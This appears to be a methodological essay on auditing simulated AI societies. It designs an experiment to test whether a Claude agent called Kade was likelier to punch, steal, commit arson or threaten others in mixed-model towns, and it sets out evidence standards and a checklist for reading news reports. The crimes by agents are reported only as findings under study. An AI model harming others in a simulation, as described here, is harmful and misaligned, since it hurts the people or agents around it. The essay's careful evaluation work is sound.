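The hypothesis is that a Claude agent is more likely to commit a crime in a mixed town than in an all-Claude town. A full test would compare the two kinds of town, and it would run for 15 days because Kade, the Claude agent behind the original claim, broke no rules until the tenth day.

**Measure.** An all-Claude town has ten Claude agents and a mixed town has two, so counting every Claude agent's crimes would give the all-Claude town five times as many chances to record one. The researchers should instead pair each mixed town with an all-Claude town and choose the same two roles in both in advance. A town counts as affected if a Claude agent in either role successfully punches, steals or commits arson. Threats don't count, so only two of Kade's three offences would be included.

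**Roles.** To separate the effects of role and model, the researchers could arrange the ten roles in a circle in random order and give two neighbouring roles to Claude, the next two to GPT, the next three to Grok and the last three to Gemini. For each new mixed town, they would move every model along by one role. After ten towns, Claude and GPT would each have filled every role twice, and Grok and Gemini three times.

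To test the effect of the prompt's wording, one set of towns would use the original prompt, a second would give the criminal commands neutral names, and a third would drop the suggestion that agents can gain influence through physical dominance. Each set should include both mixed and all-Claude towns. All the prompts should omit the line that names the agent's model, so that no agent can act to fit its model's reputation.

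The researchers would preregister the hypothesis, the measure, the number of towns and the criterion for deciding whether the result holds under a new wording. For example, the share of affected towns might still have to be at least 20 percentage points higher among mixed towns.

**Coding.** A program can count the crimes, but two human coders, working blind, would have to judge whether each one was retaliation, as Kade's seem to have been. The study would then check their judgments against the logs, which show whether the victim had attacked the offender first.

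**Release.** The researchers would list every town, including pilots and crashes, and publish every prompt as sent and every command as issued.

### How many towns would it take?

Suppose there are k mixed towns and k all-Claude towns, and that every mixed town is affected and no all-Claude town is. If mixing made no difference, any k of the 2k towns would be equally likely to be the mixed ones. Only one of the possible selections matches the affected towns exactly, so the one-sided chance of this result is:

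1 / (2k choose k), where (2k choose k) = (2k)! / (k! × k!)

This is 1/6 (about 0.17) for two towns of each kind, 1/20 (0.05) for three, and 1/70 (about 0.014) for four.

Three or four towns of each kind are enough only if Claude agents commit crimes in every mixed town and in no all-Claude town. With four of each, a single unaffected mixed town raises the probability of getting such a result by chance to 4/56, or about 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Real effects are rarely so consistent. If Claude agents commit crimes in 70% of mixed towns and 10% of all-Claude towns, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would detect the difference only 16% of the time with four towns of each kind and about 82% of the time with ten.

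Ten towns of each kind also suits the rotation of roles, and with three wordings of the prompt it makes 60 towns. The researchers could save money by running the 20 towns with the original prompt first, and the other 40 only if they found an effect. But they would then miss an effect that appears only when the commands have neutral names.

If the effect appeared with all three wordings, the claim would be robust to these changes. If the effect disappeared without the reward for dominance, the claim would be scope-limited, and a company would need to worry mainly about agents with similar incentives. If the effect disappeared when the commands had neutral names, the claim would be implementation-sensitive. If none of the ten mixed towns with the original prompt were affected, the true share of affected towns could still be as high as 26%, so the study could rule out frequent but not occasional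 corruption.

### What each kind of claim needs

Ye and colleagues match the strictness of an audit to the strength of the claim, and the same principle applies to the five kinds of claim about simulated societies. For example, it would be absurd to require sixty simulated towns from a researcher who only wants to report that an agent did something surprising.

| Claim | What it needs | What it can do without |
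|---|---|---|
| Existence | A genuine log, the full prompt and a fair label | Repeated runs, preregistration |
| Rate | A count from every run, with several wordings | A second model for comparison |
| Comparison | Repeated runs of each condition, identical except for the thing compared | An explanation of the difference |
| Mechanism | An experiment that changes the supposed cause, and an audit | Resemblance to people, if the claim is about AI |
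| Forecast | Evidence from the real setting, or a record of correct predictions | A known mechanism, if the record is long enough |

Ye and colleagues want even exploratory studies to show that a result isn't specific to one prompt, random seed or model. That is sensible for a claim about people, but too strict for a claim that some AI behavior can occur, because one well-documented run can establish that.

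The strongest claims may have the poorest documentation. Downes and colleagues scored papers from 0 to 2 on their description of their main call to a model. Papers with conclusions about policy averaged 0.72, compared with 1.00 for papers about mechanisms. This is only weak evidence, because the two groups had just 20 papers in total and the policy simulations tended to be more complicated.

Under strict grading, most findings are exploratory. Bin Tareaf graded the findings from 9,115 runs of twelve models and rated only one, the formation of shared conventions, as robust and none as transferable. Exploratory findings can still be worth following up, as long as nobody presents them as established.

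### Do these standards ask too much?

Some researchers object that every empirical method is sensitive to the choices behind it. Surveys depend on question wording, and classical simulations depend on starting conditions. Ye and colleagues agree, but reply that this is why other fields have developed routine checks. Their reply is convincing because sensitivity varies and researchers can measure it. In the rebuilt naming game, six changes made no detectable difference and one decided the result.

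The objection about cost is stronger. Ozer and colleagues paid about $51 to run their 420 teams and $26 for AI judges, but their agents typically took only eight turns each. The agents in Emergence World averaged about 1,400 actions, so repeating a long simulation costs far more. A small laboratory may not be able to afford 20 towns, let alone 60. It can still test the most doubtful part of a claim in a short experiment, list the checks it skipped and limit its conclusions. A company that can't afford repeated runs can report what happened in one town without ranking AI models by their criminality.

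A more fundamental objection is that simulations should only suggest hypotheses, because agents aren't people. Wu and colleagues similarly argue that simulations help social science mainly by revealing patterns and generating hypotheses. Ye and colleagues answer that audits are necessary because researchers already use simulations to evaluate policies.

The objection is largely right about claims about people, since an audit can't show that agents resemble humans. Ozer and colleagues, for example, conclude that their experiment supports a theory of how people learn crime from those around them. But their models were trained on a great deal of human writing about peer pressure and may simply reproduce it. The objection mostly fails for claims about AI. The same experiment directly tested whether a teammate's message changes what DeepSeek agents do, and found that it does.

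### Reading a news story about an AI society

A news story rarely contains everything a reader needs to judge the claim, but the original paper and its appendices often do.

| What to look for | Where to find it | What its absence means |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' full instructions | Appendix or released code | Nobody can say that the agents acted "on their own" |
| The number of runs | Methods or limitations section | The event may be real, but rates and rankings are unreliable |
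| How the researchers chose the run shown | Methods section | The run may be the most dramatic one |
| A definition of "crime" or "lie" | Section on measurement | The count may include threats, failed attempts or jokes |
| Results with other wordings and models | Robustness tests or appendix | The result may hold only for one prompt or one model |
| A dated plan | A public registry, such as OSF or AsPredicted | The finding is exploratory |
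| Proof that software wrote the posts | Logs and the platform's access rules | People may have written them |
| A comparison with real people or workplaces | Section on validation | The result applies only to the simulation |
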